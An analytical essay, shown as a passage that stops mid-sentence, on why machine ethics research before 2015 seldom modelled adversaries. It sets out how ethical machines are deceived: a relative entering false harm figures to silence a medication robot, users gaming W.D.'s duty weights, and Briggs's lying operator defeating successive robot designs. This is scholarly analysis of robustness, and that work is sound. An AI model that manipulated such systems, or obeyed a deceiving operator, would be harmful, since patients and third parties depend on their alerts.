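# Why machine ethics before 2015 rarely modelled adversaries

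## Machine ethics before 2015, and what modelling an adversary means

Machine ethics is research on giving machines the ability to take moral considerations into account in their own decisions. It differs from computer ethics, an older subject that concerns what people do with computers. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) gave the field's aim as building "ethical decision-making capacities directly into the machines". People in the field call a machine with such capacities an artificial moral agent, whether or not it could ever be a moral agent in the full sense.

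Before 2015, machine ethics researchers mostly tested their machines on dilemmas and example cases. They rarely tested them against an adversary, meaning someone who deliberately tries to make a machine act wrongly or to gain from its acting rightly. The omission is a little odd, because somebody has a reason to fool any machine that decides who gets medicine, money or rescue.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, trace the term "machine ethics" to a 1987 article in *AI Magazine*, Waldrop's *A Question of Responsibility*. The article begins with Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer who had tired of stories in which robots destroy their creators. Under Asimov's three laws, a robot must not injure a human being or let one come to harm; must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and must protect its own existence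 unless that conflicts with the other two. The second law sets no condition on who gives the order or why, so a burglar's orders carry the same weight as a householder's.

In 2005 the AAAI, an American scholarly society for artificial intelligence, held a symposium on machine ethics. Allen and colleagues list several contributions, including a learning model that weighed duties in cases of informed consent, a method for mechanising deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), a neural network that evaluated ethical decisions, and a tool for analysing rules through past cases. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson edited *Machine Ethics* (2011), which grew out of the symposium. The field stayed small. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched with no date limit and found 49 papers, describing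 48 machines, that met their criteria. They excluded programs that behave unethically to explore ethics, such as a lying program, so their count does not measure how much of that work existed.

### Kinds of ethical agent, and ways to build them

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the philosopher James Moor. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguished four kinds of ethical agent:

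- An *ethical impact agent* has good or bad effects, intended or not. A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time qualifies.
- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are the ground-proximity warning in an aircraft and the cash machine that must pay out the right amount.
- An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, and can work out a resolution when principles conflict.
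- A *full ethical agent* has consciousness, intentionality and free will as well. Normal adult humans are the standard case.

Moor recommended the explicit agent as the proper target because it was interesting enough to be worth the effort and not so sophisticated that it might never exist. In *How ethical is your ethical robot*, the roboticist Alan Winfield describes the step from impact to implicit agents as fairly small, the step to explicit agents as much bigger, and the gap before full agents as huge.

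The designers of cash machines did think about adversaries. A cash machine requires a card and a PIN and limits withdrawals, and *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) states that these constraints are there to deter fraud. So one of Moor's simpler categories already included a machine that engineers had protected against thieves, although the protection comes from fixed rules and the machine does no moral reasoning.

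In *Artificial morality* (2005), Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach distinguish two broad ways to build an explicit agent. In a *top-down* design, people write a moral theory or principles into the machine, which applies them to each case. In a *bottom-up* design, the machine picks up its standards from examples, feedback or simulated evolution. *Hybrid* designs mix the two. Top-down machines have usually been symbolic systems, which reason with explicit rules, logic or stored cases written by people. Bottom-up machines tend to be learned systems, whose behaviour their makers fit to examples or feedback. The line is not sharp, since a program can learn a rule from cases and then apply it symbolically. The distinction matters because it changes what an adversary can attack. An adversary might read a written rule to find ways to exploit it, or add examples to a training set.

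Moor proposed testing such a machine by comparing its decisions with human judgments about what a robot should do and, better still, by asking it for justifications and assessing those. Others proposed an ethical Turing test, which a machine passes if its moral judgments match those of an ethicist closely enough. Moor thought that good results would establish competence "inductively" for a given area. That inference is sound as long as the cases the machine meets later resemble the cases in the test, but an adversary tries to present cases that don't.

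### Benign novelty and adversarial pressure

The field did allow for unpredictability. One of Allen and colleagues' arguments for machine ethics was that engineers often cannot predict how a complex system will act in a new situation, because hundreds of people build the parts and no one person understands how the whole will respond to new inputs. Cave and colleagues later made the argument more precise. In their account, a factory robot whose only moral duty is to stop when a person walks in needs no moral reasoning, even if the person is hard to detect. Moral reasoning is worthwhile when ethicists cannot write one fully specific rule and there are too many morally different situations to list in advance.

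All of that concerns *benign novelty*, a situation the designers did not foresee and nobody arranged in order to cause failure. *Adversarial pressure*, by contrast, consists of inputs or changes that someone chooses because they make the machine fail. Moor's examples of unethical machines include one of each. A computer with the millennium bug stores years as two digits and so mistakes dates after 2000 for earlier ones, though nobody intended it to fail. A "spam zombie" is a personal computer that sends junk e-mail because somebody wrote a virus to make it do so. Moor did not draw this distinction, and he did not need it to sort agents into kinds.

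A small example shows why the distinction matters for design. Robots that look after the elderly were a stock case in the field; Yale Scientific uses one to explain that designers can foresee a patient refusing medication and program the response directly. Suppose that such a robot must decide whether to alert a carer when a patient refuses a dose. It weighs the harm of missing the dose, $h$, against the respect due to the refusal, $r$, and alerts the carer when

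$$2h > 3r.$$

All the figures here are illustrative. If respect is set at 1, the robot alerts the carer whenever harm exceeds 1.5, so it should raise the alarm for a drug whose true harm is 2.

The drug is unfamiliar, and a clerk wrongly records its harm as 1. Doubling this gives 2, which is less than 3, so the robot sends no alert. In another house, a relative who does not want the patient to recover enters 1 on purpose, with the same result. The robot cannot distinguish the two cases, and its moral reasoning is correct in both, since a harm of 1 is too little to override a refusal. An ethicist who assessed the robot's judgment on the case as recorded would pass it both times.

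The accidental and deliberate failures differ in frequency and timing. If clerks misrecord one unfamiliar drug in 200, the robot wrongly stays silent in one such case in 200. The relative causes the failure every time, and can pick a night when no nurse is due. If a second clerk records the figure independently and the alarm sounds when either figure warrants it, the accidental failure falls to one case in 40,000. A relative with the password to both records can still prevent the alarm by altering both entries, because they are then no longer independent.

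### Average error and worst error

The contrast has a simple formal statement. Let $s$ be the true situation, $x$ the record that reaches the machine, $f(x)$ the machine's decision and $y(s)$ the right decision. Let the error $\ell$ be 1 when the two decisions differ and 0 when they agree. Under ordinary conditions situations and records turn up together with certain frequencies, which make up a distribution $D$, and the natural measure of quality is the average error:

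$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,x)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),\,y(s))\big].$$

With an adversary present, the record is whatever suits the adversary best. Write $A(s)$ for the set of records that the adversary can put before the machine when the situation is $s$. The measure becomes the worst error over that set:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(s) = \max_{x\in A(s)} \ell(f(x),\,y(s)).$$

For unfamiliar drugs with a true harm of 2, the average error with one clerk is 1/200, or 0.005. The worst error is 1, because the relative can enter a harm of 1. A low average error therefore doesn't limit the worst error. Nor does a low worst error against a relative limit the average error with clerks. Suppose the software lets relatives lower a correct figure by at most 0.4. The lowest entry the relative can make is then 1.6, twice that is 3.2, and the alert still goes out. The worst error against this relative is 0,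 but the clerks still make one mistake in 200.

The worst case depends on $A(s)$, and defining $A(s)$ requires a *threat model*, a statement of what an adversary wants, knows and can do. The relative wants the robot to stay silent, so that determines which errors count. He can edit the harm field, and that determines $A(s)$. His knowledge determines whether he finds the damaging entry. A relative who doesn't know about the 1.5 threshold might enter 1.7, thinking it low enough, and summon the carer. Without a threat model, "the worst case" has no definite meaning, because an adversary who can do anything can also unplug the robot.

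An average over cases can include hostile relatives, say in one household in a thousand. This gives a reasonable first estimate of risk, and where nobody has a motive to interfere, the average may be all a designer needs. It fails as a guide to improvement because the distribution of cases shifts in response to the machine. If the designer blocks a hostile relative's access to the harm field, the relative tries the respect field or the clock instead.

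Cave and colleagues briefly raise the same difference when discussing reliability. They argue that people accept a certain average level of error from one another because they have learned to predict and manage human mistakes. Machines, however, can fail where a human usually would not. Cave and colleagues support this with evidence from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned systems and defences against them.

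### Four adversaries

The term "adversary" covers people with very different powers, and a defence against one may be useless against another. The medication robot example is enough to show how these adversaries differ.

One adversary feeds the machine false or crafted information, as the relative who types 1 for 2 does. The rules are intact, and the machine applies them correctly to a falsehood. The simplest case of misleading information that Cave and colleagues discuss is a machine that fails to detect the humans it ought to protect. This can happen without a liar, but anyone able to cause the failure could produce the same result at will.

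Another adversary alters the rules. If an intruder changes the weight on harm from 2 to 1, every record is still true, but the robot now compares 2 with 3 and keeps quiet. Cave and colleagues warn that moral reasoning systems may be easy to corrupt, "whether by malicious designers, hackers or coding errors". That list groups together an insider, an outsider and an accident, though they call for different precautions. Cave and colleagues also worry that a corrupted machine might be good at producing deceptive explanations for what it does. If so, it could score well on Moor's preferred test, which rests on how persuasive the machine's justifications are.

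Passwords and locks can't stop an owner or maker from misusing a machine, because they already have access to it. A company that runs care homes might order robots with the weight on respect set at 6 instead of 3, because every alert means sending a carer. At that setting the robot stays silent until harm exceeds 3. Machine ethicists did consider this kind of adversary to some extent. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins list the prevention of immoral use among the reasons the field gave for its work, and illustrate it with the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a retired burglar talks his robot into helping him steal. They object that misuse is often hard to recognise. It is unclear, for example, whether an elderly man misuses a robot by asking it for a fourth glass of wine. The objection is fair, but the burglar is a much harder opponent than this man, because he keeps talking to the robot instead of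 making one request and waiting for the answer.

The last adversary exploits the machine's known principles without lying or tampering. Suppose the robot judges each refusal separately. A relative who knows this coaxes the patient into refusing several different tablets, and each refusal truly carries a harm of 1. Each time, the robot compares 2 with 3 and respects the refusal, as its designers intended. After three tablets the patient may have suffered a harm of 3, twice the level at which a single refusal would have brought help. Better data or security would not prevent this. The designers would have to change the principle, either by adding up harms over time or by giving less respect to a refusal that someone else has coaxed. Whether such a refusal deserves less respect is a moral question, so security engineers cannot deal with this adversary alone.

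### Four degrees of attention

Authors can also take an adversary more or less seriously, so if we counted every reference to wrongdoing equally, we would judge the early literature too harshly or too kindly.

At the lowest degree, a work only mentions misuse. Moor, for example, names the spam zombie, an attacker's product, as an instance of an unethical machine but doesn't discuss it further. For the medication robot, the equivalent would be a sentence in the design document saying that relatives might enter false figures.

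At the next degree, a wrongdoer appears as a fixed fact in a case. The test set might include a case in which a relative has lied about the drug, and the robot has learned of the lie and must decide what to do. That can be a hard moral problem, but the liar has finished acting before the robot begins and will do nothing different if the robot's policy changes. Many of the field's dilemmas had no wrongdoer at all. In the runaway-train case that Allen and colleagues open with, nobody has put the five workers on one track or the single worker on the other.

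Modelling an adversary means representing an opponent who chooses moves in response to the machine. The designers of the medication robot would give a simulated relative the threshold and a list of fields he can edit, let him look for an entry that prevents the alert, then change the rule and let him look again. Banks already worked against opponents of this kind. Allen and colleagues describe how a card company's computer flagged Colin Allen's card after he had driven from Texas to California without using it, because a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home looked suspicious. Such a system exists because thieves choose where to spend. Allen and colleagues use the story, which includes an honest customer but no thief, to show that machines already make decisions that affect people's lives, and then ask how we would feel if an automated medical system refused someone we love an operation.

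At the highest degree, the designers test the system against real attackers. They give the working robot to people whose job is to keep it quiet, allow them the access that a relative would have, and count how often they succeed. A hired attacker may try something that the programmers of a simulated opponent didn't think of, such as setting the robot's clock forward so that the dose never comes due.

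## How large the gap was

Tolmeijer and colleagues compiled the best record of what machine ethicists built. They searched eight library databases for the word "implementation" together with any of seven names for the field, such as "machine ethics", "robot ethics" and "artificial moral agents". A paper qualified if ethical behaviour was its main concern and it either presented a system or described one in enough detail for someone to build it. The searches returned 706 results in total, probably with some duplicates, and 37 qualified. The researchers then checked related work and other papers by the same first authors until they found nothing more to add.

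For each system, the surveyors recorded how its makers had evaluated it. A *test* compares the system's output with the judgments of experts, the judgments of non-experts, or the law. A *proof* establishes that the system meets a specification, through logical derivation or a model checker, a program that searches all the states of a modelled system for violations. *Informal* evaluation means a few example scenarios, or a statement that the results look reasonable. The surveyors found no evaluation for some systems. They sent a draft to 45 system authors, 18 of whom replied, and reclassified features of only four papers as a result.

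### The 26 systems dated 1994 to 2014

The survey's tables have 50 entries, slightly more than the 48 machines mentioned in its text. Of these entries, 26 date from 1994 to 2014. They come from 25 papers, because one 2004 paper introduced two programs. The oldest is Truth-Teller (1994), which compared dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. All the others date from 2003 or later, so nearly all of the "early" record covers about a dozen years. GenEth, a program that derives ethical principles from solved dilemmas, is a borderline case because the tables date it to 2014 but the reference list gives a 2018 journal version.

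Sorted by task, the 26 look like this. The division is rough, since several systems could go in two rows.

| Task | Systems | Test | Proof | Informal | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging cases or advising on dilemmas | 13 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Controlling a robot | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Formal languages and methods for ethical rules | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Designs for software agents with norms or moral feelings | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
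| All | 26 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

Five of the nine tests used experts as the standard, three used non-experts, and one used laws.

Half of the systems judged cases or gave advice. A person described a situation, and the program returned a verdict, a recommended action or a set of similar cases. SIROCCO (2003) took an engineering case written in a special notation and returned the relevant provisions of the engineers' code of ethics, along with similar past cases. MedEthEx (2006) advised on medical dilemmas after experts had trained it. ACORDA worked through variants of the trolley problem.

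The robots come closer to situations in which somebody might want the machine to fail. EthEl (2008) oversaw a patient's medication. An overseer told it when each dose was due, how much harm missing the dose could cause, and how many hours that harm would take to reach its maximum. The medication robot in the previous section is a simplified version of EthEl, and an overseer who understated the harm could presumably have kept EthEl quiet in the same way. Its makers evaluated it on example scenarios. In Winfield's 2014 experiments, a robot had to keep another robot, which stood in for a human, from falling into a hole. The hole was a danger, but unlike an adversary, it could not respond to changes in the rescuer's strategy.

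One software agent, designed by Wiegel and van den Berg (2009), does nothing when no available action satisfies its moral constraints. This rule is cautious when nobody is trying to exploit it, but an opponent who could make every option break some constraint could immobilise the agent without lying to it or tampering with it.

None of the survey's 26 summaries describes an opponent who chooses moves in response to the machine, and none describes a trial with real attackers. Two of the systems involve a wrongdoer or an enemy as a fixed part of their subject. Ganascia's program on lying addresses an old philosophical dispute about deceiving a murderer, and Arkin's design is for armed military robots. The other 24 summaries include no adversary.

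These grades are more reliable at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Each summary is only a few sentences long, so a summariser could easily leave out a warning about misuse. They would be less likely to leave out a simulated opponent, which would have been a large part of the system and of the paper.

### What the evaluations could detect

A test that compares a system's answers with those of experts, such as GenEth's ethical Turing test, measures something close to average error, so a good score doesn't limit how bad the worst error can be.

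A model checker looks for any violation, however improbable, so it measures the worst error. If the model includes everything a hostile user can do, the proof covers hostile users too, but it guarantees nothing about actions the model leaves out. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that the method assumes a correct and widely accepted specification, and that a logical proof shows what the system will do *given certain premises*. An adversary who feeds the machine a false premise can therefore make it act wrongly without invalidating the proof.

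Thirteen of the 26 early systems had only an informal evaluation or none. The share across all 48 machines is a little over half, so the later ones did no better. Much of the lack of adversarial testing was therefore a lack of testing in general, and it would be unfair to accuse someone who tried three example scenarios of neglecting attackers in particular. It is fairer to look at the 13 early systems that did have a test or a proof. As far as the survey's categories and summaries show, none of those evaluations used an attacker.

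Attacks may not have come to mind partly because most of the machines in the survey were hard for a stranger to use, and therefore hard to attack. About three in four needed a person to prepare the input by hand. Around one in five had a user interface, and fewer than 17% let users give feedback on the output. These shares cover the whole collection, nearly half of which dates from 2015 to 2018, so they may differ for the early systems.

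Tolmeijer and colleagues also remark, in a passage about culture, that almost all the systems assume that the user cannot influence the output. They are complaining that the machines offer hardly any way to add cultural or societal preferences, though out of context the remark looks like a comment on security.

As a claim about who controls the result, the remark would be wrong about at least one well-known program. W.D. (2004), named after the philosopher W. D. Ross, works with several duties that can conflict. For each possible action $a$, the user enters a number $d_i(a)$ for how far the action satisfies or violates duty $i$. The program multiplies each number by the weight $w_i$ of that duty and picks the action with the highest total:

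$$S(a) = \sum_i w_i\, d_i(a).$$

Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a doctor is deciding whether to override a patient's refusal of treatment. The duty to benefit the patient has weight 1 and the duty to respect autonomy has weight 2. An honest doctor enters 1 for benefit and −1 for autonomy for overriding the refusal, a weighted total of −1. She enters −1 and 1 for accepting it, a total of 1, so the program advises her to accept. A doctor who has already decided to override enters 2 and 0 for overriding and −2 and 1 for accepting. The totals are now 2 and 0, so the program advises him to override.

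As long as some duty carries weight, a user can get any action endorsed by entering suitable numbers. The set of records $A(s)$ open to a dishonest user contains every possible entry, and the worst error is 1 in every situation. This doesn't mean W.D. was badly designed, because a person who sincerely wants moral advice has no reason to lie to the program. But a user who wants its endorsement to show to somebody else, such as a hospital review board, may have a reason to lie, and the program then needs safeguards against false entries.

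### What the survey leaves out

The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues has no category for attacks, so it cannot prove that nobody attempted one. If a system's makers had briefly tried to fool it and written a paragraph about the results, Tolmeijer and colleagues could only have recorded this under "informal", alongside non-adversarial demonstrations.

Their selection rules also remove the work in which opponents are most likely to appear. Besides programs that behave unethically to explore ethics, they left out simulations of artificial agents meant to show how ethics emerges, for example through simulated evolution without any validation. Agents in such simulations often have to cope with others that exploit them, as is usual for game-theoretic moral agents, which earn points by cooperating or cheating. The rules also exclude complete books and theses, where a researcher has the most room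 to develop an opponent. When several papers by one author describe similar systems, the rules allow only one, so a hostile user added in a less comprehensive follow-up would not show up.

The search terms also narrow the record. A fraud detector makes decisions that matter morally, and its designers have to think about thieves, but they would not describe their work as machine ethics. The survey can therefore support a claim only about people who thought of themselves as building ethical machines, not about everyone who built machines with moral consequences.

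The omission seems to go deeper than a missing column in a table, because even in 2020, reviewers who criticised the field's evaluations did not ask for tests involving attacks. Tolmeijer and colleagues complain that the field has no benchmarks, few data sets and no consensus on what the correct output would be. They ask domain experts to help assemble "the types of cases prevalent in that domain", with answers on which the experts agree. Such a collection would be a great improvement on three example scenarios, but it would still measure average error, because prevalent cases are those that arise without anyone trying to make the system fail.

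Their complaint partly excuses the builders. To count a successful attack, a tester must know what the machine should have done. When ethicists disagree about a dilemma, nobody can be certain whether an adversary has tricked the machine into the wrong answer or into the other defensible one. The excuse is limited, though, since no ethicist would defend withholding medicine because a relative typed in a false number.

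### Where the founders drew the field's boundary

The field's programmatic writing mostly separated machine ethics from other subjects, so it did little to make up for the systems papers' silence about adversaries. In its description of the 2005 symposium, AAAI contrasted machine ethics with "computer hacking, software property issues, privacy issues" and other topics normally assigned to computer ethics.

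This is a sensible way to introduce a new subject, but it separates hacking from the machine's moral conduct, although a hacker may be the reason the machine behaves badly. The papers' titles suggest what the participants had in mind. The contents list published by AAAI (2005) opens with papers on a "safety valve" based on common sense, Asimov's laws, programmable moral theories, and the ambiguous ethical status of robots. Titles are weak evidence, since a paper on Asimov's laws could easily include a discussion of adversaries.

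Anderson and Anderson repeat the division in the opening lines of their 2011 volume, *Machine Ethics*, where they treat preventing improper use as a matter for the ethics of people who use machines. Misuse is then a failing of users, and the remedy is to improve their ethics. A designer who accepts this division has little reason to ask whether the machine's own reasoning could withstand a user with bad intentions.

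Moor's classification of ethical agents, which he published in 2006 and restated for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, does not depend on whether an agent can be fooled either, so an agent that anyone can fool can still count as an explicit ethical agent.

In *Moral machines*, Wallach and Allen (2009) identify the problem as "ethically blind" software, which makes decisions without explicit moral reasoning. The metaphor suggests adding that reasoning, but a machine that had it could still be deceived. Wallach's short account of the field in Philosophy Now, *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, names power grids, financial networks and lethal weapons as the places where computer systems are most likely to harm a number of people at once. All of these attract attackers, but the passage is concerned with harm for which the systems themselves can be responsible.

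Of these works, a critique would be the most likely to discuss adversaries. Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, examined the common proposal to constrain intelligent systems with machine ethics to secure good social outcomes. His abstract attributes the approach's inherent limits to the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of artificial agents and the complexity of the world. A machine could run into all of these limits even if nobody were hostile. The abstract shows which difficulties a critic at the very end of the period considered most important, but it doesn't establish that he overlooked adversaries. Hostile people are part of the world's complexity, and an abstract has no room for every risk in an 18-page article.

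Hibbard (2005) was also concerned about the people who decide machines' motives. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, a paper submitted to the AAAI symposium, he feared that intelligent machines would end the roughly equal distribution of intelligence among members of society and so reverse a long trend towards equality. He called for a broad political movement to regulate the machines' motives. His concern comes close to treating owners and makers as adversaries, but his remedy is political and doesn't give designers an adversary to include in a test.

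### An operator who lies

One author in machine ethics, Briggs, did take adversaries seriously. In a short 2012 paper, *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, he objected that existing systems all assumed somebody had already supplied the morally relevant facts, such as whether a soldier was surrendering. A robot has to work these out from its sensors and from what people tell it. He wrote that the field had not yet tackled "head on" the problem of getting correct input to the ethical reasoner.

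To isolate that problem he made the ethics trivial. His imaginary robot knocks down towers of coloured soda cans, and its single moral rule forbids it to knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to somebody who is absent. Any wrongdoing must then come from faulty input, because the rule itself is too simple to get wrong. Briggs sets a "nefarious operator" against a series of designs:

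- The original robot refuses the order to knock down the red tower. The operator steers it into position with basic movement commands, tells it to go straight, and it drives through the tower. Nobody had given it a rule connecting "go straight" with the destruction of whatever stands in front.
- With that gap closed, the robot can also converse, and it accepts whatever the operator tells it. He says that its sensor is faulty and that the red tower is really green.
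- The next version trusts its own sensors over his word. He claims that the owner has given him the tower, which no sensor can check.
- The last version stops believing the operator altogether once he has ordered something unethical. He gives up. Ordinary users then complain that the robot is useless, because someone who has merely forgotten which tower is whose can no longer explain the mistake.

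This sequence shows most of what makes adversaries difficult. Every repair prompts a different lie, and the only complete defence also shuts out honest people. The designers also cannot list all the tricks in advance, because the red tower might be hidden behind another, or a neighbouring tower might topple into it, and each new ability of the robot adds more possibilities. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a machine to work out which consequences of an action matter without examining all of them. Briggs imagines a robotic weapons platform so busy calculating the millions of ways its operators might misuse it that it fails to defend against the enemy.

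Briggs himself proposes that the robot question the operator to find out whether he knows the rule, whether he realises that the command will destroy the forbidden tower, and whether he wants to go ahead regardless. Only someone who meets all three conditions intends the wrong. Briggs admits that the robot must judge the operator's honesty from the operator's own answers. He also suggests that the robot keep a running measure of trust in each operator and use it to decide how much effort to spend looking for manipulation, but he concedes that calculating this measure is a problem in itself. He offers no complete solution. The closest he comes is citing work by Bridewell and Isaac (2011) on doctors whose patients may be lying to obtain painkillers, where the doctor has to weigh ill intent against simple ignorance.

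On the scale of attention, Briggs counts as modelling an adversary because his operator picks each trick after seeing the previous one fail. But he does this in a thought experiment, playing both sides himself. He did not report a program that searched for lies, or give people a working robot and tell them to deceive it.

Briggs also quotes others who saw the difficulty. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello wrote in 2006 that some humans would fail to meet their obligations when working with robots, and that this made for "a very challenging class of situations". A year earlier, the same three researchers had produced one of the 26 systems, a logic of obligation in which a theorem prover could verify ethical reasoning. The survey's summary of that system doesn't mention the concern, which illustrates how a survey of systems can leave out problems that researchers had raised.

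Briggs understands the purpose of machine ethics as ensuring that robots behave ethically, especially when an operator orders something unethical. That operator also has the strongest motive to deceive the robot. If he is right, attackers belonged to the central case of machine ethics from the beginning, and the founders defined the field in a way that left out part of that case.

### How far "rarely" holds

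Whether machine ethicists "rarely" considered adversaries depends on how much attention counts as considering them. "Rarely" is probably wrong if passing mentions count. Moor mentioned a spam zombie, Bringsjord and colleagues mentioned unreliable humans, and a full reading of the early papers would very likely turn up more examples. Some systems, though not many, handled cases that included a wrongdoer as a fixed fact.

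It is fair to say that machine ethics research before 2015 rarely modelled an opponent. None of the 26 systems surveyed is recorded as doing so, and the one clear example outside the survey is a thought experiment. The summaries are short and may omit a simulated opponent, but even three such omissions would amount to less than 12% of the systems. The claim applies only to research that called itself machine ethics and set out to build ethical machines, because the survey does not cover game-theoretic agents or programs that lie.

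Only 13 of the early systems had a test or a proof, and none of them was tested against a real attacker. That sample is too small to show that such tests never happened. If each team had independently had a one in ten chance of trying an attack, all 13 would have skipped it about one time in four ($0.9^{13} \approx 0.25$). But we can fairly safely rule out that teams normally attacked their own machines. If half of them had done so, the chance of finding no case among 13 would be about one in 8,000.

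## Explanation one: roots in moral philosophy

Machine ethicists took many of their test cases from moral philosophy, which may be why they tested a machine's decisions but not how easily someone could deceive it. A moral philosopher usually asks what a person ought to do once the facts of a case are settled. Someone who learned ethics this way will naturally check whether a machine reaches the right verdict on a described case, and may never ask who supplied the description.

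This explanation is a reconstruction, since nobody in the field seems to have offered it as the reason for the missing adversaries. The nearest remark is Colin Allen's reply to an interviewer who asked a different question, why so little work existed on giving machines ethical sensitivity. Allen (2010), in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the field was new, that engineers prefer well-defined problems and that philosophers like controversial topics. He said philosophers gravitate towards hard cases because that is where they can test theories against intuitions.

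A relative who lies about a patient's medicine gives philosophers little to argue about, because everybody agrees that he is in the wrong and that the patient should get the medicine. Philosophers would therefore tend to leave out cases that are morally easy but practically difficult, and most attacks on a machine are of that kind.

### Cases that arrive with their facts

The trolley problem shows this habit most clearly. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) uses a version taken from a 1967 work by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is heading for five people tied up on the track. A lever would divert it onto another track, where it would kill one person. Whoever stands at the lever knows everything that matters, including how many will die either way and that the lever works. Somebody presumably tied the five people up, but that person has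 no further role in the problem.

The certainty is deliberate, because a philosopher who wants to find out whether numbers matter morally has to hold everything else constant, as an experimenter would. If the bystander could doubt that there were five people on the track, the philosopher couldn't tell whether she refused to pull the lever on moral grounds or because she didn't believe the report. Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Ethics: the design and governance of ethical AI and autonomous systems*, defend the trolley problem on related grounds. They argue that people's judgments about such cases are data from which a researcher can derive a principle, then test it by changing the details. They also say that the problem should not influence the design of driverless cars or any other autonomous system.

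Suppose instead that a man with a grudge against the person on the side track falsely shouts that five people are on the main track round the bend. The bystander pulls the lever and kills the man's enemy. Her moral reasoning is the same as in the ordinary case, and an argument about whether five lives outweigh one would not have helped her.

Some machine ethics programs followed the same order, establishing the facts first and applying morals second. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, describe logic programs that predict the consequences of each option and then apply moral rules to them. Charisi and colleagues describe a later agent that has a ranked list of principles, such as "do no harm", and chooses the action with the least serious violations according to that ranking. It relies on outside sources to identify which principles each action would violate.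 Anyone who controlled those sources could control the agent's choices, however well its designers had ranked the principles.

### Tests that compare verdicts

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, an interrogator questions a hidden machine and a hidden human, and may ask whatever seems most likely to expose the machine. This makes the interrogator a mild opponent. In 2000, Allen, Varner and Zinser adapted the idea to morality with a "comparative moral Turing test", which Winfield and colleagues describe. The interrogator receives pairs of morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, and picks the less moral action in each pair. The machine passes if the interrogator picks the human's action more often.

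This version drops the part of Turing's design that most resembles an attack. The interrogator can't follow up a suspicious answer or lie to the machine to see what it does. Allen and his co-authors criticised their own test for a different reason. People often behave badly, and the public would tolerate harmful decisions less from a machine, so doing better than a person may be too low a standard.

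GenEth went through a similar test. As Charisi and colleagues explain, each of its training cases pairs two actions, one more ethical than the other. Whole numbers record how far each action involves features such as harm, benefit or respect for autonomy. GenEth then uses inductive logic programming, which searches for general rules that fit a set of examples, to find a principle that accounts for which action is preferred in each case. The numbers are part of the input, so somebody has settled the facts of each case before the search begins.

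Anderson and Anderson showed GenEth's decisions to five ethicists and asked whether they agreed. Agreement ranged from 75% to 100%. The most contested area was whether a health care worker should accept a patient's decision about treatment as final or try to change the patient's mind, which Anderson and Anderson noted was also the most ethically sensitive for humans. The panel was a good way to measure agreement, and the finding is useful, but the ethicists were not asked to look for false descriptions that would lead GenEth to a harmful decision.

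The founders' accounts of their aims fit the explanation only in part. In Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), *Towards Moral Machines*, Michael Anderson recalls that the project was originally meant to give evidence that systems could raise ethical concerns before they were fully developed, that ethics is "representable and computable", and that principles can guide an autonomous system's behaviour. These are all claims that something is possible, so one working example supports them, and a successful attack on that example doesn't refute them. Anderson adds that he and his wife deliberately kept to immediate, practical concerns because most people thought machine ethics was science fiction. Researchers who have to persuade sceptics may build a demonstration before they consider adversaries, whether or not they have a background in philosophy.

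Allen's route into the subject is also mixed evidence, because this founder came from another part of philosophy but started with a question from moral philosophy. He found the problem of how to make a machine behave ethically on a leading AI researcher's list of topics on which philosophers could help. Allen insists that he is "not an ethicist", and he had worked mostly on animal cognition. But he recruited an ethicist, Gary Varner, and began by asking whether a computer could calculate what Kant's or Bentham's theory requires.

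### A murderer with nothing to hide

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's work on the ethics of lying is the best test of the explanation, because it is about deception and its central case contains an enemy. In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant attributed to Immanuel Kant the view that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether the friend he is pursuing is hiding in our house. Kant had not published such a view, but he defended it when challenged. According to *Kant and Lying to the Murderer at the Door*, Constant himself held that nobody owes murderers the truth, because they have no right to it.

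Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, compares the case's place in eighteenth-century debate with that of trolley cases today. He points out that the murderer traditionally pursues his victim openly, weapon in hand. The householder has no doubt about what the murderer wants.

*Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (Ganascia, 2007) contains three versions of the householder, following Aristotle, Kant and Constant. Ganascia wrote them using answer set programming, a form of logic programming suited to general rules that have exceptions. Such a program can treat a statement as false whenever it cannot prove it, which is called *negation as failure*.

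Ganascia wrote into the program, as a fact, that murder is the consequence if "I" tell the truth. The murderer doesn't appear in the Aristotelian and Kantian versions, which record who is speaking and whether the speaker tells the truth or lies, but not who is listening. Constant's theory depends on whether a particular person deserves the truth, so Ganascia added a listener to that version. But the listener is only a name, with no purpose to reveal or conceal.

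The versions reach their decisions as follows:

- In the Aristotelian version, lying and murder are both bad and neither ranks above the other. Half of the program's solutions tell the truth and half lie. If Ganascia adds a rule that a lie is better than a murder, the truthful solutions disappear.
- The Kantian version ignores consequences and considers whether everybody could adopt the same rule. If everyone had a right to lie, nobody could trust anyone, so the householder tells the truth and gives up his friend.
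- Constant's version tells the truth to every listener except those who don't deserve it, and to them it lies.

Constant's exception depends on this rule, where $L$ is the listener and $C$ a consequence:

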